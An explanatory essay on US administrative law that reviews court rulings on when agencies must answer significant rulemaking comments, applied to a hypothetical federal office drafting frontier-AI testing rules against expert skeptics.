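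The disclosure rule may not last. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, then on the D.C. Circuit, dissented in part from the radio decision. He argued that Portland Cement has a shaky legal foundation because section 553 requires only notice of a rule's terms or subject and does not mention studies. He now sits on the Supreme Court, which has never decided the question. Until it does, the D.C. Circuit's judges will keep applying the disclosure rule, and an office that withheld its key tests would risk losing its own rule in court unless the law changed.

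## Which skeptical comments require an answer

Section 553 requires an agency to consider the comments it receives, but it mentions neither replies nor studies. Courts added the duty to reply, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, because judges could not otherwise tell whether an agency had considered the comments. This duty looks more secure than the disclosure rule because the Supreme Court has endorsed it. It covers only significant comments, so the Commerce office must decide whether the laureate's letter is significant.

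### Where the duty comes from

The classic statement of an agency's duty to answer comments comes from *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1977. The Commission had restricted the films and sports that pay-cable channels could show because it feared the channels would buy up programs that people watched for free. The court struck down the restrictions and wrote that "the opportunity to comment is meaningless unless the agency responds to significant points".

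Judge Antonin Scalia, who later joined the Supreme Court, described the duty more narrowly in the D.C. Circuit's *Thompson v. Clark* (1984). The Interior Department had raised the application fee for certain oil and gas leases from $25 to $75. It received 1,854 comments and dismissed them together, saying that most just stated support or opposition and that none presented "substantive views". Scalia thought this might be an exaggeration, but he upheld the rule because none of the comments the plaintiff singled out had data or analysis refuting the department's reasons. Many people complained that the fee would drive out small players, but the department had already considered that and wanted casual speculators gone. In Scalia's view, an agency's failure to answer a comment matters only if it shows that the agency overlooked something relevant.

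The U.S. Supreme Court put the duty more strongly in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), a dispute over overtime pay for mortgage-loan officers. It listed the steps of a rulemaking, including a duty to consider and respond to significant comments received during the comment period. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, notes that courts had previously treated silence as a sign of poor reasoning, but the Court now described a reply as a step the Administrative Procedure Act itself requires. The Court made the remark in passing and did not explain it. Justice Kavanaugh might object to it, as he did to the disclosure rule, but Levin doubts he would get much support, because four of his frequent allies have relied on it in a dissent. The Court also cited Thompson for the duty, so Scalia's limits on it probably survive.

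### How a comment crosses the threshold

In footnote 58 of *Home Box Office*, the D.C. Circuit explained which points count as significant. An office could apply the footnote as three questions:

1. Does the comment bear on a finding that the rule needs?
2. Does it give evidence or reasoning for its claim?
3. Would the rule change, or become hard to defend, if the comment were right?

A comment requires a reply only if the answer to all three questions is yes. For the last question, the office has to assume for the moment that the commenter is right. It cannot skip a comment because its own experts think the comment is wrong, since it has to explain that disagreement in its reply.

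The evidence behind a comment doesn't need to be strong. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), a local group had objected that the environmental study for a nuclear plant in Michigan ignored energy conservation. The nuclear regulators asked the group to explain its objection, and it declined. The Court held that the regulators didn't have to pursue the objection further, because a commenter must show why an alleged mistake might affect the result and may not rely on "cryptic and obscure" hints. But it also approved the regulators' standard, under which an objector needs to offer only enough to make reasonable people inquire further. Although the case concerned a license, courts apply the same idea to rules.

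Judges find it harder to agree on whether a comment would have changed anything. Levin describes two appeals courts that disagreed about the same comment on a tax regulation. A New York conservation group had warned the Treasury that part of the regulation might discourage people from donating land rights. The Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2021 that the Treasury had answered too briefly. A few months later, the Sixth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had not needed to answer, because the group had left the Treasury "to guess" how the warning applied to that part. The Supreme Court divided in a similar way in Ohio v. EPA. The four dissenters thought that only one comment had raised the decisive objection, that it had done so ambiguously, and that the supposed error probably hadn't affected the rule.

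An agency that leaves a borderline comment unanswered risks drawing judges who think it required an answer. Writing a paragraph in reply takes much less work than dealing with a remand, so the agency should probably answer borderline comments. Levin relays the common worry that this kind of caution lets rich interest groups slow an agency down by submitting huge numbers of comments. The agency can limit the delay by answering each argument once, no matter who makes it or how often.

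### What a famous name adds

The answers to the three questions do not depend on who wrote the comment. In *Home Box Office*, the Justice Department, the federal government's own expert on competition, had criticized the cable restrictions as anticompetitive. The D.C. Circuit called its arguments "basically speculative" because the Department had assumed without evidence that more competition is always good, and said in a footnote that the Commission had not needed to rebut them. The Department and others had also made a narrower argument, that broadcasters probably enjoyed monopoly profits. One study had found that television stations earned 20 percent on their sales in 1969, against 8 percent in manufacturing. The court faulted the Commission for never considering that broadcasters might therefore be able to pay more for programs and keep cable from outbidding them.

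The office therefore doesn't have to answer one sentence about science fiction just because a Turing Award winner wrote it, but it may have to write several pages in response to a graduate student with good data. Ignoring a reasoned objection from the laureate would still be reckless. A leading scientist who explains a view about their own field will usually give enough reasons to require an answer. Levin suggests that courts ask whether the agency could reasonably have failed to take account of a comment, and the office would struggle to defend overlooking an objection that was widely read in the field. A judge may also take the author's standing as a sign that the point matters.

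An agency can win the main scientific dispute and still lose in court on a smaller point it failed to address. In AT&T Services v. FCC (2021), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Commission's highly technical finding that new uses of a radio band would not cause serious interference. But it remanded one issue because the Commission had not properly answered broadcasters' request to reserve a small part of the band for mobile licensees. A skeptic who asks the agency to exempt one class of models, and explains why, may therefore be a greater legal threat to a rule than one who disputes the whole idea of AI risk.

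### Five submissions

Suppose the office proposes to test whether frontier models can help a person make a pathogen and whether they can carry out a cyberattack without human direction. It receives five submissions.

The laureate writes in a letter that AI doom is science fiction and that the office should withdraw the rule. The office does not have to answer, because the letter gives no evidence or reasoning, but a one-sentence reply would still be sensible.

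A computer scientist sends the office a paper in which eight frontier models attempted long tasks and nearly all of them lost track of their plans within a few hours. The office must answer the paper in the part of the rule on cyberattacks, because a model that cannot keep to a plan probably cannot carry out an attack alone. The office does not need to answer it in the part on pathogens, where a person would do the planning and the model would only give advice.

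A security engineer might submit a comment reanalyzing an incident that the office cited, in which an AI agent broke into a company's network. The engineer might find from the logs that nobody had told the agent to stay out and that an ordinary firewall would have stopped it. If the office relied mainly on this incident, it must answer the comment. If it also had a dozen other incidents and several controlled tests, it could argue that the rule would stand without this one, but after Ohio v. EPA, leaving the comment unanswered on that basis would be a needless risk. The engineer has also, in effect, proposed firewalls as a cheaper remedy, and the office should respond to that separately.

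Suppose a team of forecasters files a careful critique of estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The office used no such estimates, because its statute defines catastrophic risk by a much smaller number of deaths, so it owes the forecasters no answer. Levin cites a similar 1992 Ninth Circuit case in which commenters thought the EPA had counted too many inactive mines. The court held that the number was irrelevant because the EPA's question was whether runoff from such mines was likely to be contaminated. But the office should reread its proposal before relying on this argument. If the proposal mentioned a survey's 5 percent median for extinction, even as background, the forecasters can plausibly say that the office used the figure.

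Suppose ten thousand people send the agency nearly the same letter, drafted by an advocacy group, arguing that the cost of testing would stop small developers from releasing models openly. The agency must answer that argument once, and the number of copies does not make it any stronger. If the letter had only asked the agency to stop the rule, the agency would not have to answer it. But the agency still has to look for senders who added something of their own. If one of them runs a hospital's diagnostic software on a model the rule would cover, and gives cost figures, the agency needs to consider that letter separately.

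### Mass comments and comments written by AI

Campaigns of this kind are becoming more common, including the very large ones that a small number of rules attract. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine 2026) reports that published comments on rules at regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Marcum and Paine point out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they get.

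The counts have also been unreliable. Until September 2026, a person who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, and the site added that number to the total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test that raised one proposal's count from 310 to more than a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, but the true figure was about 164,000. If the office wrote that "most commenters" supported its view of AI risk, it would be making a weak argument that might also rest on a false count.

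Agencies cope with the volume by grouping comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, concluded in 2011 that nobody has to read every copy of an identical letter. Levin adds that agencies use sorting software and may give one answer to an issue that many people raised. The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a House bill introduced by Representative Higgins of Louisiana, would let agencies post a single sample of a mass comment with the number of copies, but would not change how they must consider such comments.

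AI makes it harder to group similar comments. Software can find template letters by their shared wording, but a campaign can now use a model to word one argument in ten thousand ways. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. Discarding those comments would be risky, because whether a comment requires an answer depends on what it contains, and a sound objection is still sound if a person used AI to draft it. The Higgins bill would require agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment, and to adopt a policy on computer-generated comments, but it would not ban them.

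The office would do better to group comments by argument and check their citations. AI models sometimes invent studies, and a comment whose only evidence is an invented study gives no basis for its claim.

Agencies also use AI to read the comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a rule, opposes it or is neutral. Sorting comments by position does little to identify the significant ones, because a supporter may point out a fatal error in the cost estimate while thousands of opponents add nothing new.

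Ascher and Lewis, on the Yale blog Notice & Comment, cite a D.C. Circuit warning that an official who relies on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. A judge would probably say the same about a skewed AI summary. Aida, on the same blog, imagines an agency that prompts a model to rebut every critical comment, so that nobody has to consider whether a critic is right. The agency's response to comments might be long and fluent, and a judge might have trouble noticing that nobody had weighed the criticism.

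### Evidence that arrives after comments close

An agency can generally ignore late comments. Quimbee's *Reytblatt v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes how a critic of a rule on nuclear plant safety tests sent a second letter two months after the comment period closed. The Commission did not mention the letter in its final rule, and in 1997 the D.C. Circuit held that it did not have to. The reason is mostly practical. In *Vermont Yankee*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated a warning that agencies would never finish anything if people could demand a new hearing whenever a new fact turned up.

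An agency may not rely on facts that it knows have changed. In a 2011 case about cement kilns, the D.C. Circuit faulted the EPA for refusing to reconsider emission limits that it had calculated partly from kilns that another of its own rules was about to put in a different category. If CAISI's staff learned in October that a test result in the proposal was wrong, the office could not publish the rule in December as if the result were correct.

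People with important new evidence can also petition the agency to change a rule after it is final. In American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng (1987), the Agriculture Department had allowed trainers to put chains on the legs of show horses, and a study the department had funded later found that such chains injured the horses. The department declined to revise its rule, and the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back because the department had not explained why. Courts rarely intervene in such refusals, but they are more willing to when a central fact behind the rule has changed.

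The office faces a stricter test when the late evidence is its own. The Securities and Exchange Commission had required many mutual funds to have an independent chairman and mostly independent boards, and the D.C. Circuit told it to consider what this would cost. The Commission readopted the rule eight days later, with cost estimates drawn partly from a private pay survey that was not in the record. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006), the court threw out the requirements because the public had no chance to comment on that material.

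An agency may still add data that confirm what it has already published or that answer a comment, since otherwise every reply would start another round of comments. But it must reopen comments if the new data are critical to the rule. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in 1995, when it held that the Fish and Wildlife Service should have taken comments on a late groundwater study it had relied on heavily to list an Idaho snail as endangered. If CAISI ran new pathogen tests in the fall and the office could not justify the rule without them, the office would need to publish the tests and allow perhaps 30 days for criticism.

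### Criticism that nobody filed

Skeptics make many of their best-known arguments in interviews and essays, and the office has no general duty to search for them. A plaintiff usually cannot raise an objection in court if nobody raised it with the agency. Levin notes that an agency must still justify its "key assumptions" even if no commenter questions them, an exception the D.C. Circuit applied in Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA (2014).

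The assumption that a frontier model gives an attacker real help would be a key assumption. If LeCun had disputed it in newspaper interviews but not in the docket, the office would not have to answer him, but it would still have to defend the assumption. The office could add the published criticism to the record and answer it there. Somebody would probably attach the interviews to a comment anyway. Levin says that agencies may pass over points that a commenter states obscurely or buries in a long document, but the office would be unwise to rely on that when the point is already well known.

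### A comment that events overtook

Results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly a good comment can go out of date. The test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

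Suppose a skeptic had submitted a comment in May citing the March scores and arguing that a model this bad at learning new environments could not attack a network it had never seen. Comments closed in June, and the office planned to publish its rule in December. The office would still have to answer the comment, because it addressed the cyberattack finding, gave evidence, and, if the skeptic was right, meant that part of the rule had little point. Later events might make the comment easy to answer, but it would remain in the record.

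If the office had other evidence that models can break into unfamiliar networks, it could probably cite the November scores in its reply without a new round of comments. If it made the scores its main evidence, it should reopen comments, because the skeptic could reasonably dispute what they show. The gap of almost 30 points between the two setups suggests that part of the result came from the software around the model. The office might reply that attackers can write such software too. The skeptic might answer that winning at games is still very different from hacking a bank.

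An office run by skeptics would have the opposite problem. If it had proposed in May to drop the testing rule because models scored under 1 percent in March, it could not safely make that decision final in December on the March figure alone, because it would know the figure was out of date for the best models. If the new scores had come out a week after the final decision, a court would normally judge the decision on the old record, and the concerned experts would have to petition for a new rule.

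## What courts accept and reject as an answer

Once the Commerce office knows which comments it must answer, it has to write answers that a judge will accept. An answer's length is a poor guide to whether it will succeed in court. The Federal Communications Commission once successfully defended part of a decision with two footnotes, but lost another part even though the Food and Drug Administration agreed with the commission.

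### Two answers about cell phone radiation

The Commission last updated its limits on radio waves from phones and towers in 1996, and the Second Circuit upheld them in 2000. The limits protect only against waves strong enough to heat the body, and researchers disagree about whether weaker waves do harm. In 2013 the Commission asked the public whether it should revisit the limits, and in December 2019 it decided to leave them unchanged.

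In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2021), the challengers cited research linking weak radio waves to damaged sperm, poorer memory in adolescents and other problems unrelated to cancer. About 200 people had told the Commission that exposure had made them or their relatives ill. The American Academy of Pediatrics had asked for limits that accounted for children, and the Interior Department had warned about harm to migratory birds.

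On harms other than cancer, the Commission relied mainly on the FDA. It cited an FDA web page stating that the "weight of scientific evidence" had not linked cell phones with any health problems, and a 2018 press statement that reached the same conclusion from the "totality" of the evidence. It added that no expert health agency had expressed concern about the limits, that most of the filings were unscientific and that the rest were unpersuasive.

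Two of the three judges found this inadequate. They accepted that the Commission deserved a lot of deference, because the subject was technical and because it was declining to start a rulemaking, a decision courts rarely second-guess. But the FDA had said only that it had looked at the evidence and was not worried, without explaining why the studies on memory or sperm did not change its mind. That left the court no reasoning to defer to, and the Commission could not fix that by repeating the FDA's conclusion. The Commission had even less basis for relying on other agencies' silence, since nobody could tell whether they had considered the studies. It had also not mentioned the Interior Department's concerns about birds. The court said the Commission could have found that evidence too weak, but should have addressed it.

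The Commission's answer on cancer survived. Two studies published in 2018 had found more tumors of certain types in rodents exposed to radio waves. In a footnote, the Commission gave four reasons why the larger study's results did not carry over to people:

- The rats and mice received radiation over their whole bodies.
- They received more of it than the limits allow for people.
- They received it for longer than people do.
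- The researchers used 2G and 3G signals, not WiFi or 5G.

A second footnote cited a detailed critique of both studies by an international commission on radiation protection. All three judges thought this was enough, although the FCC had ignored a report by the World Health Organization's cancer agency after specifically asking for comments on it.

Each of the four reasons was about a particular study, so a reader could check it against that study, whereas nobody could check a general appeal to "the weight of scientific evidence". The reasons were not overwhelming. Toxicologists often give animals high doses on purpose, because a small effect would not show up in a few hundred rodents at ordinary doses.

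Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented on everything except cancer, examined the studies herself, which the Commission had not done. The adolescent memory study urged caution until other researchers confirmed its findings. A review of research on human behavior listed 31 studies that found no significant effect and 20 that found one, and at least four of those 20 found an improvement. Another paper discussed an international exposure limit much higher than the American one, so its findings might not apply to the levels in dispute. Henderson also thought the Commission was right to rely on the FDA, which Congress had put in charge of radiation from electronic products. The Commission has few if any biologists and could not force the FDA to write more, so she did not see what else it could have done.

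The majority replied that Henderson's analysis, which discusses the studies in about four pages, probably would have been enough if the Commission had written it, assuming that her sources fairly represented the evidence. The Commission could have asked the FDA for its reasons and, if the FDA gave none, found reasons elsewhere. A week earlier, the same court had upheld the federal alcohol bureau's decision on a vodka maker's health claims. The bureau had consulted the FDA, gone through the studies, and explained why it agreed with the FDA on each. Henderson thought that case raised a different legal question, but it shows that a non-medical agency can review health studies and explain why it agrees with an expert agency about them.

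The court sent the decision back for a better explanation and took no position on the science. The 1996 limits stayed in force.

An AI office could easily repeat the Commission's mistake on memory and sperm. Suppose the laureate submits three studies in which frontier models gave amateurs little help with laboratory work, and the office replies that CAISI has reviewed the totality of the evidence and finds the risk serious. That reply does not address the studies. A much better reply would be that two of them used models from 2024 and the third gave participants only an hour.

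### The greenhouse gas finding

The Environmental Protection Agency faced much better organized opposition in 2009, when it found that greenhouse gases endanger people, and it won on every scientific point. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set emission standards for new cars if their pollution may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Justia's *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. EPA* (2012) recounts that the agency made the finding after the Supreme Court confirmed in Massachusetts v. EPA (2007) that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants. The finding led to limits on car emissions and then to permit requirements for the largest factories and power plants, so industries and several states had a lot of money at stake.

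The EPA received more than 380,000 comments on its proposal, about 370,000 of them from mass-mail campaigns. The rest included detailed arguments that the warming might be natural, that the temperature records were unreliable and that climate models could not be trusted. The agency published eleven volumes of responses, organized by subject, so a reader could look up an objection and find the EPA's reasons for rejecting it.

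In November 2009, after comments had closed and a few weeks before the EPA issued the finding, somebody leaked thousands of emails and documents from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Skeptics thought the emails showed leading climate scientists manipulating data and keeping critics out of journals. Ten groups of objectors, including Texas and the coal company Peabody Energy, petitioned the EPA to reconsider. They also listed mistakes in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarizes climate research, because the EPA had relied heavily on those reports.

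The EPA denied the petitions in 2010 and gave its reasons in three more volumes. Its staff had read the emails and concluded that they were candid discussions among scientists about how to handle large, messy data sets. For each alleged mistake, the agency asked whether it was a mistake and, if so, whether the finding depended on it. For example, the IPCC had overstated how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The EPA agreed that the figure was wrong but had not used it.

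The challengers sued over both the finding and the refusal to reconsider it. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. E.P.A.* (2012), a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel rejected their challenges to the science. They had argued, among other things, that the EPA handed its judgment over to the IPCC and two American scientific bodies. The judges disagreed because the agency had used those bodies' reports as evidence and drawn its own conclusion. They said it did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question. The ruling is consistent with the later radiation case, because these reports set out the studies behind their conclusions and the FDA's statements did not.

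The challengers also argued that the science was too uncertain. The EPA had relied on the physics of how the gases trap heat, records and reconstructions of past temperatures, and computer models to conclude that human emissions very likely caused most of the recent warming. "Very likely" is the IPCC's term for a chance of at least 90 percent. The court held that some remaining uncertainty did not make the finding unlawful. It also held that the EPA did not have to specify a minimum level of risk, because the agency could act on a small chance of a large harm or a large chance of a smaller one.

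The objectors' remaining request was that the judges re-weigh the evidence themselves. The judges answered that this was not their role. They would ask only whether substantial evidence supported the EPA's conclusion, and they had already concluded that the agency had considered the opposing evidence too. The leaked emails did not change this, because the objectors had not shown that the emails undermined anything the finding depended on.

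The full court declined to rehear the case in December 2012. Judges Janice Rogers Brown and Brett Kavanaugh dissented, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc., et al. v. EPA*, but mainly over what the Clean Air Act authorized. The Supreme Court declined to review the finding, but in 2014 it agreed with some of the dissenters' criticism and cut back the permit requirements. The EPA has since repealed the finding, but the 2012 decision remains the fullest example of an agency defending a scientific judgment against determined experts.

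An AI office could copy the EPA's method, but matching its evidence would be harder. The IPCC had been assessing climate research for about twenty years, and its reports summarized thousands of studies. The nearest equivalent for AI is an international safety report that dates only from 2024. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the concerned experts, and the laureate would certainly point this out. The office could still use the report for its account of particular experiments, but it would have a weaker case if it cited the report as proof that the experts had settled the question.

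### Diagrams that the EPA did not mention

The EPA lost a much smaller case in 2018 because it ignored parts of its own sources. The agency scores hazardous waste sites from 0 to 100 and may put a site on its national cleanup list if it scores at least 28.5. In the D.C. Circuit's *Genuine Parts Co. v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2018), two companies challenged the listing of polluted groundwater beneath Indianapolis. The site scored 50 because the EPA treated two layers of water-bearing ground as one. It would have scored below the cutoff if the two were separated by a layer that water could not easily pass through. The agency's rules required it to treat the two water-bearing layers as separate unless it had enough data to show they were connected.

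The EPA cited several studies of the area, and three diagrams in them showed a continuous band of clay, or of a mixture called till, between the two layers. The companies' consultant submitted one of the diagrams with comments on the proposal. In reply, the EPA cited records from two wells and wrote nothing about the diagrams.

The judges thought the well records did not refute the companies' claim, because records of drilling at two spots cannot rule out a band running between them. The records even showed clay and till at about the depths where the companies said the band was. The EPA also relied on a report's statement that the layers were probably connected, but the report's next sentence described places where they were not. In court, the government's lawyers offered a decent explanation, that "till" can include a lot of sand, so the band might be part of the upper layer. The court disregarded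 this explanation because the EPA had not given it when it issued the rule. The court canceled the listing without dissent, adding that the EPA might yet find convincing evidence for its view.

The companies lost their other argument. The EPA had counted more than 96,000 people as potentially at risk because they drank from wells within four miles, although the groundwater appeared to flow away from those wells. The agency had responded to this comment that it lacked the data to map the flow across the whole area, and it had explained years earlier, when it created the scoring system, that measuring the flow would cost too much for a quick screening tool. The judges accepted this reasoning. The EPA was arguably less certain about the direction of the water than about the clay, but it had explained how it dealt with the uncertainty.

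The environmental lawyer Jaffe (2018), in *Just How Arbitrary Does EPA Have to Be to Be Arbitrary*, remarked that the EPA "has to work pretty hard to lose these cases." That seems right, since the court might well have upheld the listing if the EPA had written a page about the diagrams.

The laureate could challenge the AI office in the same way by reading its sources closely. Suppose a CAISI report finds that a model doubled the number of volunteers who could plan an experiment with a pathogen, but a table near the end shows that it did not increase the number who could carry it out. If the office quotes the first result, it has to address the second. Perhaps the volunteers had too little laboratory time for a difference to appear, or perhaps planning is the step that stops most attackers. Either explanation could be a good answer if the office gives it in the final rule.

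### Glyphosate and the EPA's own guidelines

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", partly because some studies had linked it to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. The EPA's pesticide office thought it was not likely to cause cancer.

The Ninth Circuit's *NRDC v. USEPA* (2022) describes how the EPA's own research office told the pesticide office in December 2015 that, in assessing glyphosate, it was sorting studies too crudely into those that proved a cause and those that didn't. An outside panel of advisers then concluded that the EPA had departed in several ways from its 2005 guidelines on assessing cancer risks, including in how it dismissed tumors in rodents. Many panel members thought the EPA had not shown convincingly that glyphosate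 was safe, while others thought chance could explain the tumors. The EPA responded to the panel but changed very little, and in January 2020 it adopted the label "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

The EPA lost because its own paper contained a contradiction. The agency wrote that the available evidence on non-Hodgkin's lymphoma did not allow a conclusion either way, but then treated the lack of a conclusion as support for "not likely." The court held that it could not do this under the guidelines it claimed to be following, which reserve "not likely" for cases where the data are strong enough to rule out concern and have a separate label for inadequate information. If the case had been only about a disagreement between scientists, the EPA might have won under Marsh.

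All three judges agreed to cancel the part of the decision on human health and send it back to the EPA, but to leave in place the new label instructions meant to protect wildlife. Glyphosate stayed on sale. The EPA withdrew the rest of the decision a few months later.

The ruling is especially relevant to AI because many questions about it have no known answer yet. If an office run by skeptics found that tests of a model's ability to escape control were inconclusive, it could say so and decide that an expensive rule was premature. But it could not call the tests "inconclusive" in the technical report and then claim "no meaningful risk" in the rule. An office run by concerned experts would have the same problem if it turned inconclusive tests into a finding of danger. Once NIST finishes its guidance on measuring how much a model helps an attacker, anyone suing over a rule will compare the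 office's tests with that guidance line by line, so an office that departs from it should say where and why.

### The states that dropped out

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court focused less on scientific disagreement than on a question about the EPA's calculations. Smog drifts across state lines, and the Clean Air Act requires each state to control pollution that harms its neighbors. The EPA proposed to reject 23 states' plans for doing so as inadequate, and to impose a single federal plan on those states and three others. The final federal plan covered 23 states, but not exactly the same 23 whose plans the EPA had proposed to reject.

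The agency decided how much pollution each state's power plants and factories should cut by comparing the cost of different controls with how much they would improve the air downwind. It looked for the point where spending more would achieve very little, which it called the "knee in the curve", and required controls up to that cost everywhere.

Several commenters expected courts to block the EPA from rejecting some of the state plans, which would remove those states from the federal plan. They wrote that the EPA would then need to do a new assessment. The EPA responded by adding a clause that would keep the federal plan in effect for the remaining states. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the plan no longer covered 12 of the original 23 states, which accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions the EPA had meant to address.

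Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a five-justice majority, thought the EPA had avoided the question. States have different industries, so the knee in the curve might lie elsewhere for a smaller group. The new clause showed that the EPA knew about the problem, "but awareness is not itself an explanation." At argument, the government's lawyer could not say for certain whether the analysis would have come out the same for a single state. The EPA published a fuller explanation after the argument, but the Court did not consider it. Gorsuch added that the agency had needed to explain why the plan would still be cost-effective with fewer states, though not to analyze every possible combination of them.

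Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by the three justices appointed by Democratic presidents. The Clean Air Act lets a court hear an objection only if someone raised it with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period. As Cooley PubCo (2024) quotes her, the commenters "merely criticized" the EPA for proposing its own plan before it had finished rejecting the states' plans. The EPA had answered that complaint about timing by pointing to its past practice. Gorsuch replied that the timing mattered only because some states might drop out, and that a challenger need not repeat in court exactly what a commenter wrote.

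Barrett also doubted that the objection was right. The EPA had based its cost estimates on national data for each industry, so the number of states appeared not to matter. The Federalist Society's *Ohio v. EPA* summarizes her argument that the challengers had never shown how losing some states would affect the plan for the others. She thought the omission was harmless if it made no difference. Gorsuch refused to consider whether it was harmless because the government had not argued the point.

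Barrett seems to have the better reading of the comments, because the commenters did not clearly say that the cost calculation depends on which states take part. But the EPA weakened its case by arguing both that nobody had raised the problem and that it had addressed it. The EPA could have answered the objection the Court thought decisive with a sentence in the final rule explaining that the costs came from national data.

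The Court suspended the plan for the challengers while the lawsuit continued, so it decided only that they would probably win. In March 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld the EPA's rejection of state plans from Texas and Louisiana but not its rejection of Mississippi's.

That August, the Fifth Circuit reached a result similar to Ohio in a securities case. The Securities and Exchange Commission had adopted two rules on the same day, one requiring reports on securities loans and the other requiring reports on short selling, which usually depends on such loans. The court sent both rules back because the Commission had not considered their combined cost, but left them in force in the meantime. An AI office writing the three sets of rules in the July FRONTIER text at the same time would almost certainly face the same objection.

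A commenter could also rely on Ohio when asking what a testing rule achieves if it doesn't reach everyone. Suppose the Commerce office estimates how many cyberattacks its rule will prevent, assuming the rule covers all the capable models. A commenter objects that attackers can download nearly equivalent models from Chinese developers. If the office answers only that the rule will apply to as many models as the law allows, it will repeat the EPA's mistake. It could instead answer that the downloadable models are several months behind and that defenders can use those months to fix weaknesses, or it could lower its estimate and explain why the rule is still worth the cost.

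### What separated good answers from bad ones

The answers that courts accepted addressed a particular claim and gave a reason for rejecting it. The Commission did this in a footnote about rats, and the EPA did it for the alleged mistakes in the IPCC's reports. An agency could say that the study was weak, that it concerned a different question, or that the agency's conclusion would stand even if the study was right. An agency can give that last reason much more safely if its conclusion is modest. The EPA could dismiss the mistake about the Netherlands because it had not relied on the mistaken statement.

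Admitting uncertainty did not hurt any of these agencies when they explained it. The EPA did not know which way groundwater flowed under every part of its Indianapolis site, and it did not claim complete certainty about the climate. A court faulted its conclusion on glyphosate because it was more confident than the evidence supported. An AI office might be tempted to overstate its confidence too, because a firm statement about danger looks stronger in a press release.

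The answers that courts rejected often addressed a different question from the one raised. The EPA answered an objection about a layer of clay with records from two wells, and an objection about costs with a clause about which states the plan would cover. A judge can spot this without knowing geology or economics. The office could guard against it by asking someone who did not write the rule to check whether the reply to each major objection deals with it.

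In three of the cases, the agency or its defenders gave a better explanation after the decision. Henderson supplied one for the radiation limits, the government's lawyers for the Indianapolis site, and the EPA for its smog plan, but none of these late explanations counted. This suggests that the agencies mostly had good arguments but failed to notice, before they finished, which ones they would need.

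### Whether the duty is worth the delay

Many lawyers think courts ask too much. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992, in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, that judges' demands for explanation had made rulemaking so slow and expensive that agencies avoided it. An agency can't know which objection a court will focus on years later, so it tries to answer all of them. A rich opponent can file hundreds of pages of studies and win if the agency fails to answer a single objection. Henderson, whose case had a record of more than 10,500 pages, quoted an older description of the rulemaking record as a "sump" into which the parties drop all kinds of material.

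The evidence for a general slowdown is weaker than critics suggest. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined decades of federal rules in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) and found little sign that procedure had seriously slowed agencies. But a study of finished rules can't easily detect rules that agencies never attempted.

The cases above don't show a simple trade-off between speed and care either. The EPA went from its proposed greenhouse gas finding to the final one in less than eight months, and completed the eleven volumes in that time. The FCC took more than six years to produce an order that hardly discussed the evidence on memory or sperm. But the EPA had a large staff and had been working on the subject well before 2009, and a new AI office would have neither advantage.

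Defenders of the duty reply that it exposes mistakes. In the Indianapolis case, the EPA's own sources contained evidence against it, and the public might never have learned this if the companies' consultant had not gone through them. Without a duty to respond, the EPA could have listed the site without addressing the companies' comment. The duty also protects people on both sides of a dispute. Companies used it against the EPA over groundwater and smog, while health and environmental groups used it over phones and weedkiller.

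One weakness of this reply is that the courts didn't find the agency wrong about the facts in any of the four losses. The radiation limits may be perfectly safe, and the water beneath Indianapolis may well be connected. The rulings exposed gaps in the agencies' reasoning, but we can't tell from them how often filling such a gap leads to a better decision rather than only a longer document.

The balance depends a good deal on the remedy. The D.C. Circuit sent the radiation decision back but left the limits in force, so the Commission's poor answer led mostly to more paperwork. The Supreme Court suspended the smog plan over one disputed comment, and people downwind had to breathe the pollution in the meantime. Barrett's approach would reduce the damage by excusing an omission that probably changed nothing. The D.C. Circuit had done something similar in the greenhouse gas case, where challengers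 complained that the EPA had not sent its finding to its Science Advisory Board. The court didn't decide whether the EPA should have done so, because the challengers had not shown that it would have made a difference. But this approach requires judges to guess what an agency would have done, which is hard when the subject is technical.

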